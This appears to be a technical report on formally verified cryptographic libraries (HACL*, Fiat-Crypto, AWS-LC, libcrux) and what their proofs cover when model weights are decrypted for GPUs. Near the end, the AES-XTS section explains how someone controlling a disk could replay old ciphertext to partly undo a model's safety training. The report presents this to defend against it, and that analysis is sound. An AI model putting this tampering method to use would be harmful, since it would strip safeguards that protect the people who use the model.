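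- Python: the standard version of the language includes HACL* code for MD5, SHA-1, SHA-2, SHA-3 and BLAKE2, and has had HMAC, a way of authenticating messages with a hash function, since April 2025. Python's developers began adopting HACL* after a vulnerability disclosed in 2022. Protzenko put the total at 15,000 lines in April 2025, and the files were still in the branch for Python 3.15 in June 2026. The HMAC code is a fallback, which CPython uses when OpenSSL's version is missing or disabled.
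- Mbed TLS: this TLS library, popular for small devices, has a Curve25519 key exchange from Project Everest. The code was in its source tree in March 2025, and the 2026 retrospective still lists Mbed TLS as a user.

Some of these primitives are also used on the route to the GPU, since TLS can use Curve25519 and attestation relies on hashes such as SHA-384. But they do not include AES-GCM. NSS takes its HACL* algorithms as C, and the verified AES-GCM exists only as assembly. Years of use in Firefox and Linux are therefore reassuring about Curve25519, but they provide very little evidence about the code that would decrypt the weights.

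Few outside users have adopted EverCrypt's automatic choice of implementation either. Most already had their own code for detecting processor features, and it covered more processors than EverCrypt's. Their products therefore use unverified code to select verified primitives.

### Nine years of bugs

Bhargavan, one of HACL*'s original developers, summarised its bug record in February 2026, after nine years of use. The developers twice found an error in a specification and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found errors in the unverified C support code, which is about 1,800 lines long. A typical error involved byte order (the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number) on a platform that the project didn't test.

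The support code is only about 1.3 percent of the size of the generated code, but more of the reported bugs were in it than in the specifications. This fits the pattern Bhargavan has seen across verified projects. Firefox's and Linux's developers also reviewed and tested the code they adopted, so the good record doesn't depend only on the project's own checks.

EverCrypt's developers take two precautions against specification errors. A second person compares each specification with the published standard, and the team runs the specifications on standard test inputs. This catches typing mistakes and wrong byte order, but it can miss an error that affects only rare inputs.

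Anyone using HACL* on Arm should be especially careful with the support code, because Cryspen's *Platforms* promises automated tests for x86 systems but guarantees only that the code will build for 64-bit Arm.

Bhargavan's summary doesn't give the total number of bugs or their severity, so it can't be used to calculate a bug rate or make a fair comparison with OpenSSL. The summary is also incomplete. In October 2025, CPython updated to a new version of HACL* to fix a memory leak in HMAC, which fits neither of the two categories. A memory-safety proof doesn't rule out leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs.

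Developers can record only the bugs that somebody finds and reports. Ordinary tests quickly catch a wrong result on an unusual platform, but if a C compiler adds a branch that depends on a secret, they still pass because every output is correct. An attacker who noticed the resulting timing leak would have good reason not to report it.

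## How does Fiat-Crypto produce verified arithmetic for BoringSSL?

Fiat-Crypto, which began at MIT, generates routines such as Curve25519 multiplication from a general algorithm that its developers proved correct once. HACL*'s developers instead wrote their Curve25519 multiplication by hand and then proved it correct. BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL, uses Fiat-Crypto's generated code for the elliptic curves Curve25519 and P-256. When model weights are sent to a GPU, these curves can handle the public-key steps, such as the TLS handshake and the signatures on attestation reports.

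Fiat-Crypto mainly covers field arithmetic, the bottom layer of elliptic-curve code, which consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo a large prime. This layer has to be fast, and programmers have usually optimised it by hand. The next layer contains formulas for adding two points on the curve, and the one above that is a loop that uses those formulas to multiply a point by a secret number. Key exchange and signatures form the top layer.

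### A lost carry that exposed a private key

OpenSSL 0.9.8g had a bug in its arithmetic for P-256, whose prime is

p = 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1

After multiplying two numbers, the code reduced the product to a smaller sum S and wrote it as t + c·2²⁵⁶, where t is the lowest 256 bits and c is a small carry. It then subtracted c·p, which leaves

S − c·p = t + c(2²⁵⁶ − p)

The code kept only the lowest 256 bits of this value. This was nearly always harmless, but when c was positive and t was close enough to 2²⁵⁶, the value needed a 257th bit, which the code discarded. *Practical realisation and elimination of an ECC-related software bug attack* (Brumley, Barbosa and colleagues) puts the chance of a wrong result below 10 × 2⁻²⁹ for random inputs, or about one in 54 million, and OpenSSL's random tests missed the bug.

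The bug was reported on OpenSSL's mailing list in 2007 and for years was considered a minor functional fault. Brumley and colleagues then used it to recover a server's entire private key in 633 connection attempts. They sent the server points chosen to trigger the bug only if the next digit of the key had a particular value. When it did, the server computed the wrong session key and the connection failed. The attack required a server that reused its key, which OpenSSL did by default even in a mode where the TLS standard called for a new key each time.

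In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019) looked for similar bugs and stopped after finding 26. In one library, one of 16,184 repetitive lines added a carry to the wrong variable. In OpenSSL's P-256 code, several "doesn't overflow" comments were false. The first fix was also wrong, and the discussion ended after a later version passed about six billion random tests. That many tests would almost certainly have caught the 2007 bug, but they could easily miss an error that affects one input in a trillion.

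### One algorithm for many primes

Fiat-Crypto starts from a program in the Rocq prover that represents a large number as a list of weight-value pairs. For example, 95 could be 10 × 9 + 1 × 5 or 16 × 5 + 1 × 15. To multiply two numbers, the program multiplies every pair in one list by every pair in the other, so a value x with weight u and a value y with weight v give the value xy with weight uv. The proof that this is correct takes only a few lines, because it doesn't depend on the prime or on the size of a processor register.

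The program then reduces the result modulo a prime of the form s − c, using the rule

(a + s·b) mod (s − c) = (a + c·b) mod (s − c)

The two sides are equal modulo the prime because s·b and c·b differ by b times the prime. For Curve25519, s is 2²⁵⁵ and c is 19. For each term whose weight is a multiple of 2²⁵⁵, the program divides the weight by 2²⁵⁵ and multiplies the value by 19.

Next comes specialisation. The user picks a prime and a way of dividing numbers into register-sized pieces, called limbs. For Curve25519 on a 64-bit processor, the usual choice is the same five 51-bit limbs that HACL* uses. Rocq now carries out every step that depends only on the weights. The product a₁b₄ has weight 2⁵¹ × 2²⁰⁴ = 2²⁵⁵, so it becomes 19a₁b₄ with weight 1. The same happens to a₂b₃, a₃b₂ and a₄b₁, so Rocq arrives by itself at the formula for the lowest limb that HACL*'s developers wrote by hand:

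c₀ = a₀b₀ + 19(a₁b₄ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ + a₄b₁)

The remaining code has no lists or weights, only a plain sequence of multiplications and additions much like what an expert would write. For a 32-bit processor, the user specifies ten limbs alternating between 26 and 25 bits and needs no new proof.

### How the tool rules out overflow

Up to this point, the proof is about whole numbers of any size. A processor's variables have limits, so Fiat-Crypto has to show that no value outgrows its variable. It takes a range for each input and works out the range of every later value. Suppose every limb is below 2⁵², which allows one spare bit beyond its normal size. Then:

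- each product, such as a₁b₄, is below 2¹⁰⁴
- the sum in brackets is below 4 × 2¹⁰⁴
- multiplying by 19 gives a value below 76 × 2¹⁰⁴
- adding a₀b₀ makes c₀ less than 77 × 2¹⁰⁴, which is below 2¹¹¹.

Fiat-Crypto therefore stores c₀ in a 128-bit variable. If the limbs could be as large as 2⁶¹, the bound would be 77 × 2¹²², which is more than 2¹²⁸, and the proof would fail.

The result also has to be small enough to use in the next multiplication. The code keeps the lowest 51 bits of c₀ and carries the rest, which is less than 2⁶⁰, into c₁. It repeats this up to c₄. The carry out of c₄ has weight 2²⁵⁵, so the code multiplies it by 19 and adds it to c₀. After one more carry from c₀ to c₁, every limb is below 2⁵² again. Fiat-Crypto must prove every such bound before it produces any code, whereas OpenSSL's programmers had assumed that a value would fit in 256 bits.

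Range analysis sometimes produces ranges that are wider than necessary. For example, one fast multiplication method computes (w + x)(y + z) − wy. The result can't be negative, because it equals wz + xy + xz, but an analysis that tracks only ranges treats each occurrence of w and y as a separate variable and so allows for a negative result. The programmer can supply the second expression for the range analysis, and Rocq checks that the two are equal. The range analysis is itself a Rocq program with a proof of correctness.

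### From the proof to C

In the last stage, Fiat-Crypto prints the code in C. It can also produce Rust, Go, Zig and Bedrock2, according to Rocq Prover's *package coq-fiat-crypto*. Users have to trust Rocq's kernel, the theorem statements, the printer and the C compiler. Unlike users of HACL*, they don't have to trust a solver such as Z3.

The compiler is a risk. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because GCC 7.1.1 had compiled it incorrectly, and Clang 4.0 crashed on it. There is also no proof that a C compiler will preserve the secret independence of the generated routines. As a precaution, Fiat-Crypto includes a copy of what BoringSSL's *Update fiat-crypto* calls a value barrier, which hides a value from the compiler's optimiser so that the optimiser is less likely to introduce a branch.

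P-256 is also harder to compile well. Its prime, p, doesn't suit limbs with spare bits, so Fiat-Crypto uses four full 64-bit limbs and Montgomery reduction instead. Montgomery reduction adds a multiple of p that makes the lowest limb zero, then drops that limb. Because the limbs have no spare bits, the code has to handle carries constantly, which C compilers do badly.

The speeds that Erbsen and colleagues measured, in processor cycles, reflect this difference:

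| Operation | Fiat-Crypto's C | Fastest handwritten C tested | Fastest assembly tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519, 64-bit code | 152,195 | 168,502 | 151,586 |
| X25519, 32-bit code | 310,585 | 529,812 | not tested |
| P-256 point addition | 1,143 | 1,151 | about 550 |

HACL*'s verified C took 154,982 cycles for X25519, and the Fiat-Crypto team didn't consider the small differences among the fastest 64-bit versions meaningful. Fiat-Crypto's own speed depended on multiplying an input by 19 before the main multiplication, because the result fits in 64 bits. Multiplying the product by 19 afterwards needs slower 128-bit arithmetic, and X25519 then took 174,637 cycles. The P-256 figure is for Intel's compiler, and the same code took 1,828 cycles with GCC.

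Once the general algorithms existed, supporting a new prime took little extra work. The team generated code for 80 primes it had collected from a cryptography mailing list. This code ran 1.25 to 10 times as fast as code built on GMP, a standard library for large numbers.

### CryptOpt: proofs about assembly

Assembly was still about twice as fast for P-256. In 2023, *CryptOpt*, by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, introduced a tool that searches for fast x86-64 assembly by trial and error. It starts with a random but correct translation of Fiat-Crypto's output, then repeatedly reorders instructions or swaps one for an equivalent. It times each version on the actual processor and keeps the change unless it slows the code. A full run tries 200,000 changes.

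A separate checker then compares the assembly chosen by the search with Fiat-Crypto's version. Like SAW, it runs both on symbolic inputs, and it applies algebraic rules to test whether their outputs are equal. The team proved the checker correct in Rocq, so users don't have to trust the search. They also don't have to trust a C compiler for these routines, because the final theorem connects the original algorithm directly to a model of x86-64 instructions.

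The assembly was on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's output and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's across ten processors. Searching for and checking all 18 routines took 20 to 40 hours per machine. Checking alone took 0.29 seconds for a Curve25519 multiplication and 1.07 seconds for P-256.

### What BoringSSL uses, and where it runs

Google first shipped the generated Curve25519 code in Chrome 64 and the P-256 code in Chrome 65. BoringSSL's maintainers later generated a new 64-bit version of Curve25519 without consulting Fiat-Crypto's developers. Combined with handwritten lookup tables, it ran more than twice as fast as the assembly it replaced. The maintainers also generated a 32-bit version of P-256, which they had never thought worth writing by hand.

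BoringSSL is the TLS library in Chrome and Android. In 2019, most of Google's servers also used it, and Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of all HTTPS connections opened by browsers used Fiat-Crypto code. The project's later slides, *Fiat Cryptography A Formally Verified Compiler for Finite Field Arithmetic*, give the share as "probably over 95%". Other libraries have also adopted the code, including Amazon's AWS-LC and ring, a Rust library whose P-256 arithmetic appears in Debian's *p256.c*.

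The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) still cites BoringSSL as Fiat-Crypto's main deployment, and mentions a verified bare-metal server that uses the tool. Inside BoringSSL, verified code now reaches above the bottom layer. BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography* and the library's P-256 source file together give this division:

| Part | Origin | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Field arithmetic in C for Curve25519 and P-256 | Fiat-Crypto | Yes, but programmers edited some 64-bit files afterwards |
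| Field arithmetic in the library's CryptOpt assembly | CryptOpt | Yes, including later edits to the calculations |
| P-256 point doubling and addition | Bedrock2, translated to C | Yes, apart from a support file |
| P-256 loop over the secret number, table lookup, division and data conversion | Handwritten | None from Fiat-Crypto |

The edits to the C files replace operations such as addition with carry, which programmers have got wrong before. Programmers also edited the CryptOpt files, but they reran the checker on the result. Unit tests cover the remaining changes, which help debuggers and other tools trace function calls.

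BoringSSL added the verified point formulas recently, first to the version of P-256 that doesn't use the older optimised assembly, according to *Import Bedrock code for P-256 point double, add*. A later change, *Replace most of P-256 assembly code with C*, made key exchange on 64-bit Arm about 12 percent slower in full-size builds but left it almost unchanged on x86-64. The maintainers were evidently willing to give up some speed to have less assembly. In builds designed to save space, key exchange on Arm took about half as long as before.

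### What the proofs leave out

The handwritten code around the verified routines also handles secrets. To multiply a point by a secret number, BoringSSL builds a table of 17 entries and uses a few bits of the secret at a time to choose one. Its lookup function reads every entry and keeps the one it needs, so the memory addresses don't reveal the choice. If a programmer replaced this with an ordinary table lookup, the code would leak the secret even though every Fiat-Crypto proof would remain valid.

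The verified point-addition function's name ends in `vartime_if_doubling` because its running time can change if both inputs are the same point. The handwritten loop that calls it must ensure that this timing difference never reveals anything about the secret.

Signatures depend on additional unverified code. Checking a P-256 signature requires arithmetic modulo the number of points on the curve, a second large number, and BoringSSL's P-256 file uses general-purpose routines for this arithmetic. Fiat-Crypto's proofs also don't cover encoding keys and signatures, checking certificates or running the TLS protocol. BoringSSL's Fiat-Crypto directory has no file for P-384, although the tool can generate the arithmetic, so an attestation report signed with P-384 would get no benefit from the generated code.

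Fiat-Crypto's code doesn't encrypt the weights file, because AES-GCM doesn't use arithmetic modulo a large prime. Poly1305, which computes the tags in ChaCha20-Poly1305, does use such arithmetic, modulo 2¹³⁰ − 5. Kuepper and colleagues generated assembly for multiplication modulo this prime, but BoringSSL's Fiat-Crypto directory doesn't include it. A developer would still need separate verified code for ChaCha20, which encrypts the data.

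## Which parts of AWS-LC are covered by proofs?

The proofs for AWS-LC, the cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services (AWS), cover a short list of algorithms on particular processors. The list includes AES-256-GCM, which matters most for a weights file, but its proof doesn't apply to the version used on many new servers. AWS-LC's engineers mostly took code that was already in use, much of it inherited from BoringSSL and OpenSSL, and proved it correct afterwards. By contrast, HACL*'s developers wrote new code along with its proofs, and Fiat-Crypto generates code from a proved algorithm.

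### Proving code that already exists

Boston and colleagues, who carried out the first of these proofs, considered it risky to rewrite mature cryptographic code because one new mistake could be devastating. Leaving the code unchanged also preserves any certification it holds. They therefore kept their specifications and proof scripts in separate files and ran the proof tools alongside the normal build, so a fault in a tool can't alter the library.

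The specifications are written in Cryptol. The specification for AES-GCM's encryption step is a single expression that pairs each input byte with its position and XORs it with a byte of the encrypted counter. Cryptol specifications also run as programs, so engineers can try them on published test cases.

SAW, the tool that compares compiled code with a Cryptol specification, can't process all of AES-GCM at once because the formulas grow too large, so the engineers start with functions that call no others. Once SAW has proved that a function matches its specification, it uses the specification in place of that function when checking the functions that call it. The engineers repeat this until they reach the functions that applications use.

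Engineers can also use a specification in place of a function that nobody has proved correct. The AWS-LC proofs do this for `OPENSSL_malloc` and `OPENSSL_free`, which allocate and release memory. If either function misbehaved, for example by allocating memory already in use, the proofs would no longer be reliable for the running program.

The fast parts of AES-GCM and SHA-384 are written in x86-64 assembly. SAW's companion tool, Macaw, recovers the instructions from the compiled binary, and SAW runs them on symbolic inputs, as it does with C code. Assembly has few accepted rules about safe memory access, but these routines access only memory that the surrounding C code controls. SAW can therefore check every read and write against its memory model for C, as *Macaw* (2024) explains. This extends the proof to the boundary between the C and assembly code.

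### The 2021 proof of AES-256-GCM and SHA-384

The first proof covered eight functions in EVP, the interface that programs written for OpenSSL use to call cryptographic algorithms. Boston and colleagues proved memory safety and functional correctness for AES-256-GCM and SHA-384. The work took about nine person-months, including some time spent improving SAW. AWS-LC's code for the two algorithms was identical to BoringSSL's at the time, so the proofs applied to both libraries.

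The proofs held only for fixed input lengths. The team chose lengths that exercised every branch and boundary case. The remaining risk was a loop that went wrong at some other length, so the engineers read the relevant loops by hand to make this less likely.

The proof did not cover side channels. The code uses the processor's AES instructions, which avoid table lookups that depend on secrets, so a timing leak of that kind is unlikely. Ruling one out would require a separate proof.

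### How the tools fit together

SAW doesn't support 64-bit Arm, the processor type in Amazon's Graviton servers. AWS built another tool, NSym, which runs Arm machine code on symbols. Peng (2024), in *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, described how the two combine for SHA-384:

1. In SAW, engineers assume that the Arm assembly meets its Cryptol specification, and prove the C code around it.
2. A translator converts the Cryptol specification into OCaml, the language in which NSym takes its specifications.
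3. In NSym, engineers prove that the assembly meets the translated specification.

This connection is weaker than the one on x86-64. AWS assumes that a result in NSym still holds under SAW's model of memory, and that the C code passes its arguments to the assembly correctly. The translation also replaces some of Cryptol's loops with recursive functions. Engineers verified that the loop and function bodies match, but did not verify the overall loop structure. EverCrypt's developers, by contrast, proved that their calls from C into assembly preserve the guarantees on both sides.

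For public-key algorithms, AWS-LC relies on s2n-bignum, a library of handwritten x86-64 and Arm assembly. *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* (Harrison, 2024) reports that every function in the library has a correctness proof in HOL Light. According to *Adoption of High-Assurance and Highly Performant Cryptographic Algorithms at AWS* (Kostic, Becker et al., 2024), the proofs make no assumptions about the compiler because they cover the exact bytes of the object file. Users still have to trust the specifications, HOL Light (whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long), and the processor model, which AWS tests against real hardware on random inputs.

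AWS-LC previously used Fiat-Crypto's code for X25519. The s2n-bignum replacement was on average 153 percent faster on Graviton 2, partly because AWS wrote separate versions for different chips. Running the Graviton 3 version on Graviton 2 would make it 51 percent slower. The replacement took about one person-year to write, prove and integrate. Kostic and colleagues thought this worthwhile because AWS handles 50 million TLS requests per second, so customers would notice even a very rare arithmetic error.

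The s2n-bignum proofs also cover timing. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* reports that by October 2025, AWS had proved secret independence and memory safety for every assembly routine it had identified for use in AWS-LC. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) presents a logic for such proofs and tries it on s2n-bignum, but leaves speculative-execution attacks for future work.

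The proof of key exchange on the P-384 curve combined several of these tools. SAW checked the functions that applications call, and the formulas for points on the curve, against a Cryptol specification. A tool translated that specification into Rocq, where the team proved that it correctly computes multiplication in the P-384 group.

At the bottom layer, the SAW proof assumes that field arithmetic meets a specification taken from Fiat-Crypto. The standard configuration instead uses arithmetic from s2n-bignum, which AWS proved against a different specification. No machine-checked proof shows that the two specifications agree. Both describe arithmetic modulo the same prime, so a disagreement would be surprising, and a developer can avoid relying on this agreement by building AWS-LC with Fiat-Crypto's arithmetic.

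### Current coverage

AWS publishes its SAW and NSym proofs in a separate repository, whose README lists the algorithms they cover and their caveats. The table below follows Ecosyste.ms' *awslabs/aws-lc-verification*, which reproduces a version of that README from around June 2025, except for the last three rows, which follow the version AWS published in May 2024.

| Algorithm | Processors | Status | Main caveats |
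|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256-GCM | x86-64 with AVX but not AVX-512 | Listed | Whole 16-byte blocks, 12-byte nonces and 16-byte tags only; no additional data |
| AES-256 key wrap (KW and KWP) | x86-64 with AVX | Listed | Selected input lengths only |
| SHA-384 and SHA-512 | x86-64 with AVX; Arm Neoverse N1 and V1 | Listed | On Arm, the assumed join between SAW and NSym |
| HMAC with SHA-384 | x86-64 with AVX | Listed | Callers must clear the working memory before reusing it |
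| HKDF with SHA-384, which derives keys from a secret | x86-64 with AVX | Removed since May 2024 | Selected output lengths only |
| ECDH key exchange on P-384 | x86-64 with AVX | Removed since May 2024 | Assumes correct field arithmetic and checks on public keys |
| ECDSA signatures on P-384 | x86-64 with AVX | Removed since May 2024 | One signature length; assumes part of the signature check |

The proofs in every row also assume that the memory functions behave correctly, and none covers secret independence. The table doesn't include SHA-256 or AES with 128-bit keys.

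The engineers compiled the C code with Clang 10, released in 2020. For several algorithms, including AES-GCM and key wrap, they assume that the compiler keeps certain small functions separate, because SAW has trouble when the compiler merges them into their callers. They patch the source to enforce this before running the proof. SAW therefore checks slightly different code from what an ordinary build produces, although the original aim was to leave the library untouched.

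AWS removed the three rows by commenting them out in the README's source, and gave no reason. The library's README for version 1.67.0, from AWS (2026), omits them too. AWS may have removed them because the proofs were hard to maintain. In April 2024, an engineer found that the proofs for HKDF, ECDH and ECDSA got stuck under newer versions of SAW and the Z3 solver, but the HMAC proof also got stuck and is still listed. The proofs had needed little upkeep in 2023, when, according to Peng, only about 16 of 616 proposed changes to AWS-LC required repairs to a proof.

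The removal affects attestation, because AMD signs its SEV-SNP reports with ECDSA on P-384. Even the 2024 proof assumed that point multiplication, the main step in checking a signature, was correct. Signing occasionally has to retry with a new random number. SAW would have followed that retry loop forever, so the proof also assumed that the first number always works.

Proofs still cover much of the arithmetic. The January 2026 README lists verified s2n-bignum functions for P-256, P-384, X25519 and RSA. Some of these functions multiply a P-256 or P-384 point by a secret number. BoringSSL does this in handwritten code that Fiat-Crypto's proofs don't cover.

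### Has the length limit on AES-GCM gone?

AWS-LC's AES-GCM code is mostly covered by proofs. *Add unbounded AES-GCM verification* (RyanGlScott, April 2024) proposed replacing the fixed-length proof with one that covers the main assembly routines for any input shorter than 2³⁶ bytes, which includes every length AES-GCM allows in a single call. AWS's list of caveats no longer includes a restriction to certain input lengths for AES-GCM.

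The assembly routine for encryption processes six blocks (96 bytes) at a time and runs only on inputs of at least 288 bytes, or 18 blocks. Other routines process shorter inputs, and the proposal covered those for every length from 1 to 17 blocks, so there is no gap between the two ranges for whole blocks.

An engineer can reason about a loop of any length by stating a property that should hold before every pass and showing that one pass preserves it. This proof by induction is sound only if each use of the property refers to an earlier pass, since otherwise the argument could be circular. SAW doesn't check this condition, and AWS lists it as an assumption. The Cryptol specification also now follows the code more closely. It describes an optimised form of AES-GCM, so somebody has to confirm separately that this form agrees with the published standard.

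A developer can keep a weights file within the proved cases fairly easily by padding it to a multiple of 16 bytes and using standard nonces and tags. The restriction on additional data, an optional input that AES-GCM authenticates without encrypting, takes more thought. Additional data is a natural place to record each chunk's position so that an attacker can't swap two chunks. Within the proved cases, the developer could get the same protection by using a fresh data key for each file and the chunk number as the nonce. The loader would derive each nonce from the chunk's position, so a chunk in the wrong place would fail the tag check.

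The new AES-GCM proof exposed a bug in Z3, one of the proof tools. A feature the proof relied on could return wrong answers in the version AWS was using. A newer version fixed the bug, but the HMAC and elliptic-curve proofs got stuck with it. The engineers therefore gave AES-GCM its own environment with newer tools and kept the old tools for the other proofs. The AES-GCM proof took about 50 minutes to run in their tests.

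### Does a current server run the proved code?

AWS-LC checks the processor's features when it starts and selects the fastest code available. It has separate assembly that uses AVX-512, a set of instructions that work on 512 bits at a time. The unbounded proof requires AVX-512 to be switched off, and the proof repository describes the platform as x86-64 without AVX-512.

AWS's two READMEs differ on which x86-64 processors the AES-GCM proof covers. In the January 2026 README, AWS lists any processor with AES-NI, CLMUL and AVX, and doesn't mention AVX-512. The description in the proof repository's README is narrower, and it is more credible because it matches the condition in the proof.

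Most Intel servers that offer TDX have AVX-512, as do AMD's server chips from Zen 4 onwards. On these machines, the AES-GCM code that decrypts the weights probably has no proof. AMD's older Zen 3 servers support SEV-SNP without AVX-512, so they match the platform described in the proof.

BoringSSL has changed in the same direction. The 2021 proof also applied to its AES-GCM code, but the change *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM* introduced new assembly for processors with AVX-512 or its successor, AVX10. Another change, *Add VAES + AVX2 optimized AES-GCM*, did the same for Zen 3 and made processing long messages about 80 to 85 percent faster. The older code encrypted 3,955 megabytes per second on Zen 3, so a terabyte would take a little over four minutes. The new code would take about two minutes and twenty seconds, which gives operators who often restart large models some reason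 to want it.

Developers who prioritize the proof can make AWS-LC fall back to the proved code by using OPENSSL_ia32cap, a setting that hides processor features from libraries in the OpenSSL family. Or they can use EverCrypt, whose only AES-GCM implementation runs the same proved assembly whether or not AVX-512 is present.

AWS has no AES-GCM proof for Arm. Its proof list for Neoverse processors contains only SHA-2, although AWS-LC includes heavily optimised Arm code for AES-GCM, which Mozilla has also adopted for Firefox.

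AI may reduce the work needed to close these gaps. Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, reported that AWS engineers wrote all their HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM, a post-quantum key exchange, by hand. For ML-DSA, a related signature algorithm, the engineers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the existing code and proof and asked it for the missing proof. Claude wrote a draft, and an engineer debugged it with Claude's help. They finished two core routines in two weeks. Another routine took one week, although its ML-KEM counterpart had needed 2,800 lines of proof for 150 lines of code.

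HOL Light's kernel checks an AI's proof as strictly as a person's, so reviewers can concentrate on the specification. They still have to check that the proof script doesn't bypass the kernel, for example by adding an axiom. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), which tests language models on proofs from the s2n-bignum library, includes checks against unsound submissions.

### AES key wrap

AES key wrap is a method for encrypting short keys, which suits the data key in envelope encryption. To wrap a 32-byte data key, it splits the key into four 8-byte pieces and starts with a fixed 8-byte value, A. It then makes six passes over the pieces. At each step it:

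1. encrypts A and one piece together as a single AES block
2. combines the first half of the result with a step counter to make the new A
3. replaces the piece with the second half.

After 24 steps, the output is A followed by the four pieces, 40 bytes in all. Unwrapping reverses the steps and rejects the key unless A returns to its fixed value. An altered ciphertext would pass this check with probability about 2⁻⁶⁴. The KWP variant adds padding for keys whose length isn't a multiple of 8 bytes.

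Key wrap needs no nonce, so the calling code can't repeat one by mistake. Without a nonce, wrapping the same key twice gives the same result, but this reveals very little to an attacker when data keys are random.

The AWS-LC key-wrap proof covers wrapping and unwrapping for selected key lengths, and for every possible key of each length. The limit on lengths matters less for data keys than it would for a weights file, because data keys are nearly always 32 bytes long. A developer needs only to confirm that the proof scripts include that length, and could add it if they don't. The complete key-wrap proof ran in 215 seconds in 2024.

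### AES-XTS and tampering

AES-XTS is the usual method for encrypting disks, and AWS uses it in services including block storage. In March 2026, AWS announced a HOL Light proof of AES-256-XTS for 64-bit Arm. AES-256-XTS is the first AES algorithm in s2n-bignum, and its proof is the library's largest so far.

XTS uses two keys. For block j of a disk sector, it encrypts the sector number under the second key and multiplies the result by the jth power of a constant in a finite field. This gives a value T that depends on the block's position. The plaintext block P then becomes

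C = AES(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

with AES under the first key. Identical data in two places therefore produces different ciphertext. If the last block is incomplete, XTS borrows bytes from the ciphertext of the block before it, so the output is exactly as long as the input.

AWS's existing Arm code was hard to follow. Its loop processed five blocks per pass, had several exits and adjusted its counter repeatedly to avoid reading past the end of the buffer. The engineers gave the loop a single exit and wrote a separate branch for each possible number of leftover blocks. These changes also let them use SLOTHY, a tool that searches for a faster order of instructions. At the typical input size of 512 bytes, the new code was as fast as the old or slightly faster.

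The proof covers inputs from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes. For encryption, the engineers checked each case below five blocks separately. For longer inputs, they proved a loop invariant that tracks the registers, the values of T and the memory written so far. They proved decryption the same way, with a threshold of six blocks. Both proofs use a separate theorem about the borrowed bytes. According to AWS, proofs of secret independence and memory safety were still incomplete and covered only the routines for those borrowed bytes.

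The new code isn't among the s2n-bignum functions that AWS-LC's README listed in January 2026. Linux's own disk encryption wouldn't benefit in any case, because it uses the kernel's cryptographic code.

Even a complete proof of XTS wouldn't protect weights from tampering. The ciphertext is the same length as the plaintext, which leaves no room for an authentication tag. For any key and position, XTS decrypts every possible 16-byte block to some plaintext, so altered ciphertext still decrypts without an error.

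If an attacker who controls the disk flips one bit, the whole block containing it decrypts to 16 random-looking bytes, which is eight weights if the model uses 16-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common format for weights, about half of all random values have a magnitude of at least 1, while trained weights are usually much smaller. Each altered block also has about a 3 percent chance of containing an infinity or an invalid number, which can spread through the model's calculations and ruin its output.

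The attacker can't choose the new values this way, but can control them by replaying old data. If the disk once held an earlier version of the model in the same place under the same key, anyone who kept a copy of that ciphertext can put selected blocks back, and they will decrypt correctly. An attacker could use this to undo safety training in part of a model.

A developer who uses XTS therefore needs a separate integrity check. One option is to encrypt the file with AES-GCM before storing it on the XTS disk. Another is for the loader to compute the file's SHA-384 hash and compare it with a trusted copy of the hash. AWS-LC can compute this hash with proved code on x86-64 and on the Arm processors in its list.

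## What bugs have been found in libraries described as verified?

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two Rust libraries from Cryspen. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. Both libraries were part of a dispute in 2026 about what a developer may fairly call verified.

Both libraries provide cryptography needed on the route to the GPU. hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard way of encrypting a message to a public key. A KMS could use it to send a data key to a TEE. libcrux includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, post-quantum algorithms for key exchange and signatures that could replace the public-key algorithms there.

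### How hax turns Rust into F*

libcrux contains two kinds of code. For older algorithms, Cryspen compiles HACL* code to Rust and adds a handwritten, unverified interface. For ML-KEM and ML-DSA, its engineers write Rust directly and verify parts of it with a tool called hax. Cryspen's *libcrux* documentation describes the library as a pre-release and asks anyone who wants to use it in production to get in touch first. Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off in June 2026, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), so recent sources use either company's name for the developers.

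*The Verification Facade*, from Symbolic Software, the consultancy where Kobeissi works, explains how hax translates Rust into F*. The tool takes a program from the Rust compiler after the compiler has worked out the types. A series of 35 phases then removes features that F* lacks, such as references and mutable variables, and the last stage prints the result as F*. An addition of two 32-bit numbers in Rust becomes an addition in F* that requires a proof that the sum fits in 32 bits. The translation also carries over the programmer's postconditions.

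For ML-KEM, hax translated 16,000 lines of Rust into 28,000 lines of F*, according to Cryspen's *RWC 2025 Slides* (2025). Users have to trust hax, because nobody has proved that its translation phases preserve the program's meaning.

F* also lets a developer admit a module, which means accepting all its claims without checking them. This is sensible when working on one part of a large proof while another is unfinished. It becomes a problem if developers still admit modules in the finished product and describe them as verified in its documentation.

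### Nine bugs in code without proofs

The bug with the clearest effect on users was in code for Signal, the messaging app. Signal's post-quantum ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during a conversation, uses libcrux's ML-KEM. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* described that implementation as verified for functional correctness, secret independence and freedom from crashes. The ratchet also needed a new ML-KEM interface that produces the ciphertext in two parts. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* explains that a sender can compute the first part before receiving the recipient's complete public key.

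Between the two parts, the sender's program has to store a half-finished calculation. Signal's code, reproduced in docs.rs' *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*, stores it as a plain list of bytes. ML-KEM works with numbers up to 3,328, which need two bytes each, and a program can put either byte first. If one routine writes the number 5 as `05 00` and another reads the bytes in the opposite order, the second routine gets 1,280. The two phones will then end up with different keys, even if all the later arithmetic is correct.

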